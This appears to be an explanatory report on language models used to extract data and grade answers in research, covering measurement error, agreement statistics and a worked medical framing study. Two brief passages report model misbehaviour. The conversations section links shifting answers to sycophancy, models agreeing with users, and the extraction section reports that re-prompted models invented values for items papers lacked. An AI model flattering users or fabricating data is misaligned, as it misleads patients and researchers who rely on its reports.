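# Language models as extractors and graders in research: prompt wording, measurement error and expert checking

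## What it means to use a language model as a measuring instrument

A large language model is a computer program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text in response to an instruction. Researchers in medicine, the social sciences and computer science use these models to turn documents into data. A model may read a clinical trial report and return the number of patients, or read a social media post and label it hostile or friendly. The researchers then count, average and compare the outputs, much like answers to a questionnaire. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, call models used this way measurement instruments. The instrument is the model together with its exact instructions and settings, since changing any of these can change the data.

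The practice has spread fastest in research on programs that write text. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,334 conference papers from that field. Before 2023, fewer than 1% used a language model to grade text; in 2025, 46% did, more than the 43% that used human evaluation. Only about a third of the 2025 papers that used a model (16% of all papers that year) checked its grades against human ones. The social sciences are at an earlier stage. Desai and her co-authors collected 2,143 papers published in leading journals between 2022 and late 2025 and found 27 that took measurements with a language model, usually as input to the main analysis. In medicine, Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, counted 229 studies up to December 2025 that tested models on reviewing evidence,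 although the number of tests is weak evidence of routine use.

### Prompts, and why one prompt can give different answers

A prompt is the text a user sends to a model. To ask the same question about hundreds of documents, researchers write a prompt template, which is fixed instruction text with gaps where software inserts each item in turn. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models answer patients' questions, used templates such as "Does X work for Y?", where X is a treatment and Y is a medical condition. Many templates also include a few worked examples of the output the researcher wants.

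The model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software then selects one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature, written T, governs the conversion. If z_i is the score of token i, its probability is

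p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a case with four candidate tokens whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1 the first token has a probability of 64%, so software that draws at random from these probabilities will pick a different token about one time in three. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the first token's probability to 87%, and raising it to 2 cuts it to 45%. Every later token depends on the ones before it, so one unusual draw near the beginning can lead to a different conclusion.

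At a temperature of 0, the software always takes the token with the highest score instead of drawing one at random. The answer to the same prompt often still varies from run to run, because computers round their numbers, so the result of a long sum depends very slightly on the order of the additions. A server that handles several requests together, as a batch, may add in a different order than it would for one request alone. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the difference in the last digits can reverse the order of two tokens with nearly equal scores.

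*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured how much outputs vary when identical prompts are sent repeatedly at temperature 0. Distinct outputs appeared in about 24% of runs for gpt-4o-mini, a small commercial model, and about 9% for llama3.1-8b, a small open one. These figures count any difference in wording, so they probably overstate the variation in tasks where the model outputs only a label. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that short answers vary less because they contain fewer tokens that could change. This helps less when the model writes out its reasoning before giving the label.

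Models that run on a company's servers can also change. OpenAI warns customers that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time and provides an identifier to help them track changes (*Stochastic CHAOS*, 2026). A team that repeats a study a year later under the same model name may therefore be using a different instrument.

### Extracting, simplifying and grading

Language models do three jobs in the research this report covers. An extractor is a model told to find and return specific items from a text. Yun and her co-authors gave an extractor the title and abstract of a medical review, "Amantadine for fatigue in multiple sclerosis". It returned "amantadine" as the treatment and "fatigue in multiple sclerosis" as the condition.

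Simplifying means rewriting technical text in plain words. The same team's simplification prompt includes an example for the model to imitate, which replaces "xerostomia" with "dry mouth" and the drug name "amifostine" with "medicine". "Dry mouth" keeps the meaning, but "medicine", though accurate, no longer identifies the drug.

A grader is a model prompted to assign a label or a score to a text. Many papers call it an "LLM judge". In the patient-question study, the grader labelled the evidence direction of answers written by other models, meaning whether each answer described an outcome as higher, lower, the same or uncertain under one treatment compared with another. For amantadine, the outcome was the percentage of patients whose fatigue improved, compared with patients on a placebo.

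The output of one job becomes the input of the next. The extracted terms fill the gaps in the patient questions, and they also go to the simplifier and into the prompt from which a model writes the grading question. An extraction error can therefore affect all of these later steps. If the extractor had returned only "multiple sclerosis", the patient question would have been whether amantadine works for the disease itself, and the grading question might have concerned relapses or disability. The recorded evidence direction would then have answered the wrong question, even if every later step had worked perfectly.

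### Systematic reviews and reference labels

Researchers measure how often a model errs by comparing its answers with reference labels, which are human answers to the same questions. In medicine, many of these labels come from systematic reviews, which find, appraise and combine all the research on a question using a method fixed in advance. Cochrane, an international organisation that produces such reviews, explains in *Why evidence synthesis matters in the age of AI* that these methods are meant to reduce selective reporting and researcher bias.

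In the amantadine review, for example, the authors searched registers and databases up to July 2006 and found 13 relevant publications. Among these, five trials with a total of 272 patients met their criteria. Three reviewers selected the studies and extracted the data. They judged the quality of the trials to be poor and concluded that the evidence for the drug's efficacy was weak. In many other Cochrane reviews, two authors extract the data independently and compare their results, so a mistake by one of them shows up as a disagreement. Researchers accept the resulting data and conclusions as a standard for testing a model because of this double extraction and the published criteria.

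Reference labels can still be wrong, because people make mistakes when they extract data and sometimes read the same text differently. Yang and her co-authors had pairs of language researchers answer four yes-or-no questions about each of 110 papers. The two readers agreed on 80% to 92% of the papers, depending on the question, and a third person settled the rest. When a model's answer differs from the reference label, the error will sometimes be in the label.

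### Measures of agreement

Suppose that human experts mark whether each of 200 trial abstracts reports a serious harm, and a grader then labels the same abstracts. The counts below are invented.

| | Experts: harm | Experts: no harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: harm | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Grader: no harm | 14 | 174 | 188 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

If the experts' labels are correct, the table yields four common measures:

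- Accuracy is the share of all items that the grader labels correctly: (6 + 174) / 200, or 90%.
- Precision is the share of the grader's positive labels that are right: 6 / 12, or 50%.
- Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of real positives that the grader finds: 6 / 20, or 30%.
- The true negative rate is the share of real negatives that the grader labels as negative: 174 / 180, or about 97%.

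This grader is 90% accurate but misses 14 of the 20 abstracts that report a serious harm. Its accuracy is high despite these misses because the correct label for 180 of the 200 abstracts is "no harm". A grader that answered "no harm" every time would also be 90% accurate.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement one would expect by chance, p_e, if grader and experts each kept their own overall rates of "harm" and "no harm" but handed out the labels at random:

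κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

In the table, the experts label 10% of abstracts "harm" and the grader labels 6%. They would agree by chance on "harm" in 0.10 × 0.06 = 0.006 of cases and on "no harm" in 0.90 × 0.94 = 0.846, so the total chance agreement, p_e, is 0.852. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.852) / (1 − 0.852), or about 0.32, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The grader that always answers "no harm" has a kappa of 0. If half of the abstracts reported a harm and the grader labelled 90% of each kind correctly, accuracy would still be 90% but kappa would be 0.8.

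*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that kappa was the most commonly reported agreement measure, but only 13 of 49 studies reported it. The social science papers that Desai and colleagues examined mostly relied on plain percentage agreement or correlations, which can make an instrument look more reliable than it is.

Kappa is also limited because it combines all errors into one number, so it doesn't show whether the grader misses real cases or reports false ones. The true positive and true negative rates show how often each happens. They are also more useful than precision when a researcher applies a grader to new material, because precision depends on how common the positive label is. The grader in the table has a precision of 50% when one abstract in ten reports a harm. With the same true positive and true negative rates, its precision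 would be 90% if half the abstracts reported one.

Yang and colleagues measured adoption with an extractor, built from several language models, that read each paper and recorded whether it had used a model as a grader. On the 110 papers that people also read, the extractor agreed with them 95% of the time, but all the errors were false positives. Recall was 100% and precision was 84%, so about one "yes" in six was wrong. The reported adoption figure of 46% may therefore be somewhat too high.

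### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently an instrument gives the same answer when a measurement is repeated, and validity is how well it measures what the researcher wants to measure. A grader that always answers "no harm" is perfectly reliable but useless for finding harms. Setting the temperature to 0 can improve reliability, but it does not correct a model that misreads a text the same way every time.

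The simplest check on reliability is repeat agreement, which is how often a model gives the same answer when a researcher sends the identical prompt twice. Yun and colleagues put the same questions twice to eight models, at their default temperatures and with the same trial abstracts attached. On average, the two answers had the same evidence direction in 76.2% of pairs. If each question has one correct direction, at least one of the two recorded directions is wrong in the other 23.8% of pairs, so at least 11.9% of all recorded directions are wrong. The grader that read the answers may have made some of these errors.

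Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's output changes when the instruction is reworded but still asks for the same thing. To estimate it, a researcher must also measure repeat agreement, which is how often the model gives the same answer when the same prompt is run again, because some answers would have changed even without the rewording.

Validity is harder to establish. Researchers usually compare the model's labels with human ones, as 16 of the 27 social science papers did. Another six compared them only with labels from other software, which proves little unless someone has checked that software too. Of the 50 measurements in those papers, 8 had no reported check. Agreement with human labels also helps only if someone has decided what the label means. In 13 of the papers, the researchers named a concept in a word or short phrase without defining it, as in a prompt that asks whether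 a post is "offensive". The model then applies its own definition, which nobody can inspect.

Most studies use these measurements to compare conditions, which are the groups or settings under study, such as technical and plain-language questions. A confound is something other than the factor of interest that differs between conditions and could produce the observed difference. The measuring instrument can itself be a confound. If a grader makes more mistakes on answers to plain-language questions than on answers to technical ones, some or all of the gap in the results may come from the grader. This is called differential error because the error rate differs between conditions.

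To detect this, researchers need human labels from each condition. A calibration sample is a subset of items that both people and the model label, which statisticians can use to estimate and correct for the model's errors. In expert verification, people trained in the subject either review the model's outputs or label the items independently. Both take time and money, and many studies omit them. Of the 49 healthcare studies in the scoping review, 13 used no human experts to check the grader, and another 21 used one to four.

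## One research pipeline followed from start to finish

Yun and colleagues used language models for extraction, simplification and grading in a single study, and people checked only part of the output. They wanted to know whether a model given the same medical evidence answers differently when a patient words a question positively ("Does this treatment work?") or negatively ("Does this treatment not work?").

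The authors imitated retrieval-augmented generation, a common design for medical chatbots. In this design, software searches for documents relevant to a user's question and adds them to the prompt, so that the model can draw on them as well as on its training. A real search might return different documents for differently worded questions, so the authors skipped the search and kept the evidence fixed by inserting the same trial abstracts every time. They used trials that Cochrane reviewers had already selected.

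They started from 4,500 Cochrane reviews in an existing dataset. They kept the 3,913 that had 2 to 50 trials, then removed topics such as the organisation of health services, which left 3,430. Next they dropped every review whose trial count did not match the Cochrane Library's, which left 746, and then every review with a missing trial abstract, which left 629. These reviews had 4.9 trials each on average, and the abstracts averaged 231 words, so a typical question came with about 1,100 words of evidence.

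### Extracting the treatment and the condition

The extractor was Qwen3 Thinking 4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Llama 4 Maverick, one of the models that later answered the questions, has 400 billion. The extractor's prompt contained the review's title and abstract, seven sample questions that the extracted terms had to fit into, and three worked examples. If the review had no single main treatment and condition, the model had to output "null" for both.

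The extractor returned a full pair for 368 of the 629 reviews. It returned null for at least one term in the other 261 (41%), which the authors dropped.

This changes which reviews the results describe. A review that compares several treatments, or follows one treatment across several diseases, has no single pair to extract. In one worked example, the correct answer is also to reject a review of how hormonal contraceptives affect blood sugar in women without diabetes, because it concerns a side effect rather than the treatment of a disease. The 368 remaining reviews therefore lean towards one named treatment for one named condition. Models may be easier to sway when the evidence is more complicated, but this sample cannot show whether they are.

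The exclusions are less of a problem for the comparison between positive and negative wording, because every positive question has a negative counterpart about the same review, so both groups lost the same topics. The remaining reviews average 4.78 trials each, similar to the full set.

The extractor may have missed a clear treatment and condition in some of the 261. The paper describes a human review of the simplified terms but not of the extracted ones, so we don't know how many of the nulls or the 368 pairs were wrong.

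The first worked example in the extraction prompt mistakenly pairs the title of one review with the abstract of another. The title is from a review of behavioural therapy for obsessive compulsive disorder in children, but the abstract describes six trials of antidepressants for tinnitus (ringing or other noise in the ears with no outside source). The example's answer, "antidepressant" and "tinnitus", fits only the abstract. Both reviews exist, and both begin with a note that they were first published in the same 2006 issue of the Cochrane Library, which may explain the mix-up.

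The example may have had no effect, or it may have led the extractor to ignore titles, which would seldom matter when title and abstract agree. The mismatch would matter more if it came from the data. The dataset was made by merging two others, and a review joined to the wrong abstract could pair a patient question about one disease with trials about another. Such errors are probably uncommon, since title and abstract match in the other eight worked examples in the study's three printed prompts. Running the extractor again with a corrected example would show whether any of the 629 outputs change.

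### From terms to questions

Software inserted the 368 pairs of terms into 16 pairs of templates, which gave 5,888 question pairs. Twelve of the template pairs are single questions. Half of these concern the decision, such as whether the treatment works, is safe or is worth the money. The other half report a claim about the treatment from a relative, a friend, a doctor, online testimonials, journal articles or an AI system. The remaining four form a conversation. The patient asks how effective (or ineffective) the treatment is, mentions a friend's experience, concludes that it must be safe (or dangerous) and finally says they will take (or avoid) it.

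The paired questions are closer in meaning in some templates than in others, although the paper describes them as equivalent. "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" ask for the same fact. In another pair, one question asks whether scientific studies show that the treatment is good for the condition, and the other asks whether they show that it is harmful. Studies of both kinds can exist, so correct answers to the two questions may emphasise different findings.

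Eight models answered the questions: GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, Llama 4 Maverick, two sizes of Qwen3 and two sizes of HuatuoGPT-o1, a model trained for medicine. Each received the question and the trial abstracts, with instructions to explain its reasoning and write an answer of about 150 words citing the trials.

### Simplifying the terms

The researchers expected plain-language questions to be more vulnerable to framing, because earlier studies had found that models do worse on vague or misspelt questions. To test this, they instructed another 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to rewrite the extracted terms at roughly the reading level of a ten-year-old and keep them clinically accurate. The team, which included a physician and an expert in health communication, then reviewed the rewritten terms.

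The team removed five reviews, either because neither term had changed or because no accurate simplification existed, as with "fragile X syndrome". In the remaining 363, they edited 134 treatment terms (37%) and 104 condition terms (29%).

These figures give only an upper limit on the errors that the reviewers fixed, because they include edits that did not correct a mistake. Most of the edits standardised the wording to match expressions that people use in real health questions, such as "MS" for "multiple sclerosis" or "that lasts a long time" for "chronic". The authors do not say how many edits corrected a change in meaning.

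Putting the simplified terms into two of the templates ("How effective is X for Y?" and "Does X work for Y?") produced 726 more question pairs, bringing the total to 6,614.

The plain questions were moderately less technical than the originals, with the median score falling from 4.52 to 3.83 on a medical jargon scale of 1 to 6. After the human edits, 21 treatment terms and 32 condition terms were still identical to the technical versions because they needed no simplifying. Simplifying other terms also removed detail. One of the prompt's examples turns "adjuvant radiotherapy and/or chemotherapy" for "uterine carcinosarcoma" into "treatment after surgery" for "womb cancer". The plain question then names neither treatment, although the answering model could still find both in the trial abstracts.

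### Grading the answers

Each of the 6,614 pairs required at least three answers from each of the eight models, two to the positive question and one to the negative. That makes about 159,000 answers, far too many for people to read. The authors used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, as the grader at temperature 0. They chose it because none of the answering models came from the same family.

The grader assigned each answer one of the four evidence directions (higher, lower, same or uncertain) in response to a question about a specific medical outcome. The small Qwen3 model that had extracted the terms also wrote this question for each review. It was prompted to identify the comparison treatment and to turn the broad condition into a specific outcome from the review's results. For golimumab, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis, the outcome was the ACR50 response rate, the share of patients who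 improve by at least half on a standard set of measures. For steroid nasal sprays in children, it was the severity of nasal obstruction.

"Higher" therefore means a good result in the arthritis question but a bad one in the nasal question. This does not affect the agreement rate, since both answers in a pair are graded with the same question. Using one grading question for all of a review's technical templates causes a bigger problem. The grader judges an answer about the cost or safety of amantadine by what it implies about fatigue. If the answer discusses only side effects, the grader may choose "uncertain" because the answer does not mention fatigue, even when the trials give a clear result.

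The authors acknowledge that they did not systematically check the grader's labels against human ones. Their evidence is indirect and comes from a test on 216 questions in MedEvidence, a benchmark that requires models to reproduce the conclusions of Cochrane reviews from the underlying studies. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 66.7% correctly, compared with 65.7% for the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro. The authors argue that this score supports using the model as a grader because grading is a simpler task. The benchmark involves combining several abstracts and choosing among five labels, while the grader reads one short answer and chooses among four.

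The benchmark is probably harder than the grading task, but this doesn't tell us how accurate the grader was. A model that gets a third of the difficult questions wrong might be right 80% or 98% of the time on easier ones, and that difference matters in a study looking for a gap of a few percentage points. The benchmark also tests a different skill. It tests whether a model can work out what trials show, whereas a grader has to recognise what a text concludes, even when the text is mistaken.

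The authors compare Gemini's score with the best models' scores of 62.4% and 60.4% in the paper that introduced the benchmark, *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025). That paper's scores covered all 284 questions and used full articles where available, so they are not directly comparable with Gemini's. Polzak and colleagues also found that models seldom chose "uncertain effect" and often confused it with "no difference". They did not test Gemini, but a grader with the same weakness would struggle with cautious answers, where it must choose between "uncertain" and "same".

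If physicians had labelled a random sample of only 400 answers, the authors could have estimated the grader's overall accuracy directly, to within about five percentage points.

Google released the grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in June 2025. Since 1 December 2026, the company has automatically redirected requests for it to a newer model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a compilation of Google's announcements. The notes also list the removal of sampling parameters, which include temperature, so a new team may be unable to reproduce the original temperature setting of 0.

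### What the study found

The paper used repeat agreement on the positive questions as its baseline. It compared this with how often the answers to the positive and negative versions of a question, called a framed pair, had the same evidence direction. The rates below are averages across the eight models.

| Questions | Baseline agreement | Framed agreement | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
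| Technical, all templates | 76.2% | 72.0% | 4.2 |
| Technical, single questions | 75.4% | 72.4% | 3.0 |
| Technical, conversations | 78.4% | 70.7% | 7.7 |
| Plain language, two templates | 75.5% | 71.9% | 3.6 |

To test the overall difference, the authors fitted a logistic regression, a model of how the probability of a yes-or-no outcome depends on other factors. If p is the probability that two answers agree, the equation is

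log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × framed

where "framed" is 1 for a positive–negative pair and 0 for a baseline pair. The quantity p / (1 − p) is the odds of agreement. The estimate of β₁ was −0.219, with a standard error of 0.015. Since exp(−0.219) is about 0.80, framing lowered the odds of agreement by about 20%, from 3.2 to 1 down to 2.6 to 1.

The share of pairs that disagreed rose from 23.8% to 28.0%, so most disagreement in the framed pairs would probably have occurred even if the question had stayed the same. The change in wording added about one disagreement for every 24 pairs.

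The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although the standard error is probably too small. It was calculated as if all the pairs were independent, but each review supplied 128 of the technical pairs in each condition (16 templates times eight models), all with the same trials and the same grading question. The true standard error would have to be more than seven times the reported one for the result to lose statistical significance at the usual 5% level. Agreement was also lower for framed pairs in all eight models and for every type of question.

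It is harder to attribute the difference to positive or negative framing. The baseline repeats one question word for word, while the framed pairs change both the wording and the framing. Rewording a question without changing its framing, for example from "Does X work for Y?" to "Is X effective for Y?", might also have changed some answers. Without a control for this, the 4.2 points include any effect of rewording in general.

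Other research makes a framing effect plausible. *FramingQA* (2026), a benchmark covering law, medicine, finance and robotics, found that models gave inconsistent answers about the same fact when the assumption built into the question changed, even though the evidence stayed the same. That could explain why "How effective is X for Y?" produced the largest framing effect in the patient-question study, because its negative version, "How ineffective is X for Y?", assumes that the treatment works poorly. Yun and colleagues suggest another reason, that this question requires the model to weigh the evidence itself.

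The authors describe the disagreements as contradictory conclusions, but their measure counts "same" against "uncertain" as a disagreement just as it counts "higher" against "lower". A patient would probably notice the second kind much more.

They also compared the texts of the answers directly and found little difference between baseline and framed pairs. Similarity in meaning fell by at most 0.03, and overlap in cited trials by at most 0.04, on scales where 1 means identical. The models mostly relied on the same trials under either framing. Such measures can easily miss a reversed conclusion, since adding "not" to a sentence changes few words, so the main finding depends on the grader's labels.

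#### Conversations and plain language

The framing effect was larger in conversations (coefficient −0.404, standard error 0.030) than in single questions (−0.159, standard error 0.017). The gap generally widened from the first turn to the fourth, although GPT-5.1 and the larger HuatuoGPT model were exceptions. The paper links this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users. The patients' messages also become less alike as the conversation goes on. By the last turn, one patient thanks the model for recommending the treatment and the other thanks it for discouraging it, whatever the model advised.

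By contrast, *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026) found that unsafe answers were less common in conversations with several turns, though they were nearly three times as common when a question expressed a belief that conflicted with the evidence. That study measured whether answers were safe, not whether two answers agreed, so both results can be right. Longer conversations may make models less consistent without making their advice more dangerous.

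Plain language made no detectable difference to the framing effect. The estimated interaction, which is the difference in the framing effect between plain and technical questions, was 0.031, with a standard error of 0.045. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.12. Relative to a framing effect of −0.219, that means plain language could strengthen the effect by up to about a quarter or weaken it by up to about half. The study therefore cannot rule out an interaction large enough to matter.

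The standard error suggests that this test compared the two plain-language templates with all 16 technical ones, including the conversations. If so, it mixed the effects of language and question type. The paper also gives agreement rates for a closer comparison, in which framing lowered agreement by 4.6 points for technical questions and 3.6 for plain ones. The one-point difference between these drops is also small enough to be due to chance.

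### The authors' caveats

Yun and colleagues suggest that plain language may have made no difference because every model worked from the same abstracts. In an ordinary chatbot, a plain question might retrieve different documents than a technical one would, which could change the answer. The researchers also caution that their simulated plain-language questions changed only the medical terms and covered only two question types, whereas real patients misspell words, write in dialect and express emotion.

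The team refined its prompts repeatedly and included human checks, but says it cannot guarantee that the models extracted, simplified and graded accurately. It adds that its results show how much model outputs depend on wording. The grading questions also differed slightly between the technical and plain-language conditions, because each set used the medical terms of its own condition. The team considers this difference necessary but names it as a possible confound in the comparison of language styles. It recommends that future studies use human experts as well as models to assess the results.

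## Extracting terms and data from scientific papers

The patient-question study needed only two terms from each review's title and abstract. Researchers more often want dozens of items from full articles. A meta-analysis, which combines the numerical results of several studies, requires the number of patients, the average result and a measure of its spread for each arm (treatment group) of every trial. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models*, Cinar, Ozkose and colleagues (2026) compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.0, with human reviewers who had spent most of 2024 extracting data from 536 articles on simulations of COVID-19. Each model processed all the articles for less than $10.

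### From a PDF to a row of data

The first step is to turn the document into text. Most articles are PDF files, which record where each character sits on the page but often not which row or column of a table it belongs to, so software called a parser has to reconstruct the layout. If the headings "drug" and "placebo" are misaligned with the figures below them, the model receives the correct numbers but no reliable sign of which arm they describe. Cinar and colleagues uploaded their PDFs to OpenAI, whose software parsed them internally, and they warn that it may have missed parts of tables, footnotes and multi-column pages. Some of the errors they counted against the models may therefore come from the parser.

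Extraction tools built on language models can miss data in charts entirely. Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues tested Elicit, a commercial research tool of this kind, in August and September 2024 for *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*. Elicit could not read figures at the time, and 5 of the 20 trials in the study presented data in charts, graphs or tables.

Next, the researcher defines the fields (the items to extract), giving each a description and often a list of permitted answers. "Sample size" might mean the patients recruited, the patients who finished the trial or the patients in one arm, so a vague description can produce a correct number for the wrong group. In *Using Elicit AI research assistant for data extraction in systematic reviews*, Lagisz, Mizuno and colleagues tested Elicit on articles from seven reviews in the life and environmental sciences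 that members of the team had led. The field descriptions in their own published reviews were often too vague to use as prompts.

After the software sends the model the document and the instructions, the model may omit a value that the paper reports, usually by returning "null" or "not reported". Those are also the correct answers when the paper lacks the item, so a researcher has to open the paper to find out whether the model missed something. The model may also invent a value. Elicit, for example, sometimes recorded a conflict-of-interest statement for an article that had none.

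Other errors involve information that is in the paper. The model may report a figure for the wrong group of patients. *What level of automation is “good enough”?* (Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, 2026) describes a case in which the model gave the share of men in the whole trial (10%) instead of the share in the treatment arm (5%). A model may also put a true statement in the wrong field. Elicit repeatedly treated a mention of ethics approval as evidence of a registered study protocol, which is a different document.

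Most extractors return their answers in JSON, a text format with labelled fields that other software can read. A missing bracket or quotation mark makes the output unreadable. Cinar and colleagues first applied simple rules to repair such faults, then sent anything still broken to a smaller model told to correct only the formatting. All 536 articles yielded usable records from both models. Valid JSON can still contain wrong answers, such as an incorrect sample size.

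### Matching answers to the reference labels

The last step is to compare the extracted values with the reference labels, and the scoring rule can change the reported accuracy considerably. A yes-or-no answer either matches or it doesn't. For fields with several correct answers, Cinar and colleagues used the Jaccard index. If A is the set of answers from the reviewers and B the set from the model, the index is

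J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of answers in both sets divided by the number in either. If the reviewers list calibration, sensitivity analysis and validation, and the model returns only calibration and validation, the score is 2/3.

For free text, such as the name of a piece of software, the team counted shared words and divided by the length of the shorter answer:

overlap = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|)

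If the reviewers wrote "Covasim (Kerr et al. 2021)" in a free-text field and the model returned only "Covasim", the score is 1, because the longer answer contains every word of the shorter one. The same kind of omission lowers the score in a multiple-choice field, which may partly explain why GPT-5.0 scored 85% on free text and 66% on multiple choice.

Two blank answers also count as a match. GPT-5.0 scored 98.0% both for saying whether a paper followed a standard protocol and for naming the protocol. If most papers used no protocol, as seems likely from these scores, the naming score mainly reflects correct blanks and is weak evidence of how well the model finds names.

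### Accuracy by type of item

Across all 21 fields, GPT-4.1 averaged 78% and GPT-5.0 82%. The best result, 100%, was for whether the authors state the purpose of their simulation, but it means little because the reviewers had answered "yes" for all 536 papers. On more informative fields, GPT-5.0 scored 87% for whether the code is available for download and 71% for which kinds of evaluation the authors performed, compared with 54% for GPT-4.1 on the latter. Both models did worst at assigning the authors to academic sub-disciplines, with 32% and 37%. This field requires a judgement about affiliations that papers seldom spell out.

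The human reviewers worked in pairs and agreed on 74% of answers before a third person settled the differences. GPT-5.0 scored 82% against the final answers, but this doesn't show that it did better than people, because the 74% measures agreement between two reviewers. If the third person always sided with one of the two, the average reviewer matched the final answer in 87% of cases, which is 74% plus half of the remaining 26%. The true figure may be somewhat lower, since the third person could reject both answers. The comparison is also rough because models received partial credit.

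Cinar and colleagues suggest treating low agreement between models as a warning sign. The two models agreed on only 49% of sub-disciplines, the field where both were least accurate. They also argue that when models agree strongly but have low accuracy, the human data may contain errors. That inference is weaker, because two models from the same company may misread a paper in the same way.

Medical trials contain more numbers, which are harder to extract. In April 2025, Li and colleagues tested three models on 58 trials from six meta-analyses about hypertension, diabetes and orthopaedics. One prompt asked in general terms for study characteristics and outcomes. Another, customised for each meta-analysis, named the outcomes it used, such as bone density at the hip and spine. The table gives recall, the share of items in the reference data that the model found, first with the general prompt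 and then with the customised one.

| Type of item | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini-2.0-flash | Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical results | 21.4% → 38.1% | 44.5% → 76.0% | 38.9% → 69.7% |
| Risk of bias (such as blinding) | 73.0% → 73.0% | 70.2% → 72.7% | 76.0% → 78.2% |
| Basic study information | 52.1% → 76.0% | 63.1% → 80.8% | 75.4% → 84.1% |

Precision was much higher, between about 75% and 95%, so the values the models returned were mostly right. Omissions made up 87.8% of the roughly 22,200 errors, and incorrect values 10.3%. The rest were answers that were too vague or had the wrong unit. Gemini graded all the extractions, including its own, though the models' names were hidden from it. Two people checked 900 of its labels and agreed with 96% of them.

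Customised prompts raised recall by an average of 14.8 percentage points, with almost no loss of precision. The gain was mostly in statistical results and basic information. Some of it probably came from asking a clearer question, because the reference data contained only the measurements that the meta-analyses had used, and the general prompt did not specify which of a trial's many outcomes those were. Asking the model to review its own answers added only 1.8 points, and merging the output of all three models added 5.9.

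Bianchi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared Elicit's extractions with summaries written by trained nursing and health researchers. They rated 4.3% of the extractions as different or wrong and 45.7% as "partly equal", with important information missing. For the effect of the treatment, 19 of the 20 extractions were only partly equal, but for the study design, all 20 gave correct details beyond those in the human summary. The team notes that Elicit may have emphasised different things, so not every "partly equal" rating is a mistake.

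An open-source system for extracting trial data also did worse with numbers than with text. On five trials that its developers had not used to write the prompts, the system handled 60.4% of numerical items and 68.8% of text items correctly when it used OpenAI's GPT-4o. With the same prompts and the newer o3 model, released in April 2025, the figures rose to 74.2% and 81.7%.

An experiment with this system shows that asking a model again about missing items can lead it to invent values. The developers had GPT-4o extract items in groups of four, rather than all at once, and then asked again about each item it had reported as missing. On trials of therapy for insomnia, the true positive rate hardly changed, at about 73%, but the true negative rate fell from 70.4% to 2.8% because the model now returned something for nearly every item that the human reviewers had left blank. Accuracy dropped from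 72.3% to 54.9%. On ten psoriasis trials with few missing items, the same method raised accuracy from 84.4% to 96.3%. High accuracy on papers with few missing items therefore doesn't carry over to papers with more of them.

### Values that belong together

Most of these tests score each item separately, but a meta-analysis needs complete records. An odds ratio of 1.8 is useless unless the record also includes the exposure and outcome it connects and the conditions under which it applies. Tan and D'Souza (2026), in *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, tested how performance changes as a record grows. They used GPT-5.2 (December 2025), the most recent model in the studies described here, and Qwen3-VL, a large open model. They ran both on 52 papers from civil engineering, medicine, agriculture, environmental science and social science.

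They scored the models with F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) in one number:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An F1 score of 1 means that the model found every record and added no wrong ones. Averaged over the two models, F1 was 0.72 for the country of a study and 0.70 for its sample size. It fell to 0.26 when the model had to identify both a predictor and the outcome it was supposed to explain, and to 0.21 when the model also had to identify the statistical method. For the full record, which included the size of the effect and any conditions, F1 was 0.00.

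The models often found the right information but connected it wrongly. In 15.5% of the incorrect records, the model had exactly swapped the predictor and outcome. In a separate count of records with a statistical method, 21.6% of the incorrect ones combined a real pair of variables with a method, effect or condition from a different analysis. This mismatch happened mostly in papers that use the same variables in several tables. Checking only whether a number appears somewhere in the paper would not catch either error.

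The models also missed a larger share of the results in papers that contained more of them. For full records, average recall was 0.45 in papers with one to five results and 0.32 in papers with 31 or more. These figures conflict with the F1 of 0.00 for the same task. At a recall of 0.32, F1 rounds to zero only if fewer than about one in 400 of the model's records is correct, and the models produced far too few records for that. The two results probably come from different matching rules. The decline in recall is more credible than the zero because it compares papers scored in the same way.

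Tan and D'Souza report that all the papers in a field came to about 20,000 tokens after parsing, or roughly 2,000 per paper, which is very short for full research articles. If that figure is right, the parsed text may have left out some of the results that the models failed to extract. A single expert also wrote all the reference labels. The study is good evidence that linked values are harder to extract than single ones, but weaker evidence of how often GPT-5.2 would fail on a well-parsed paper.

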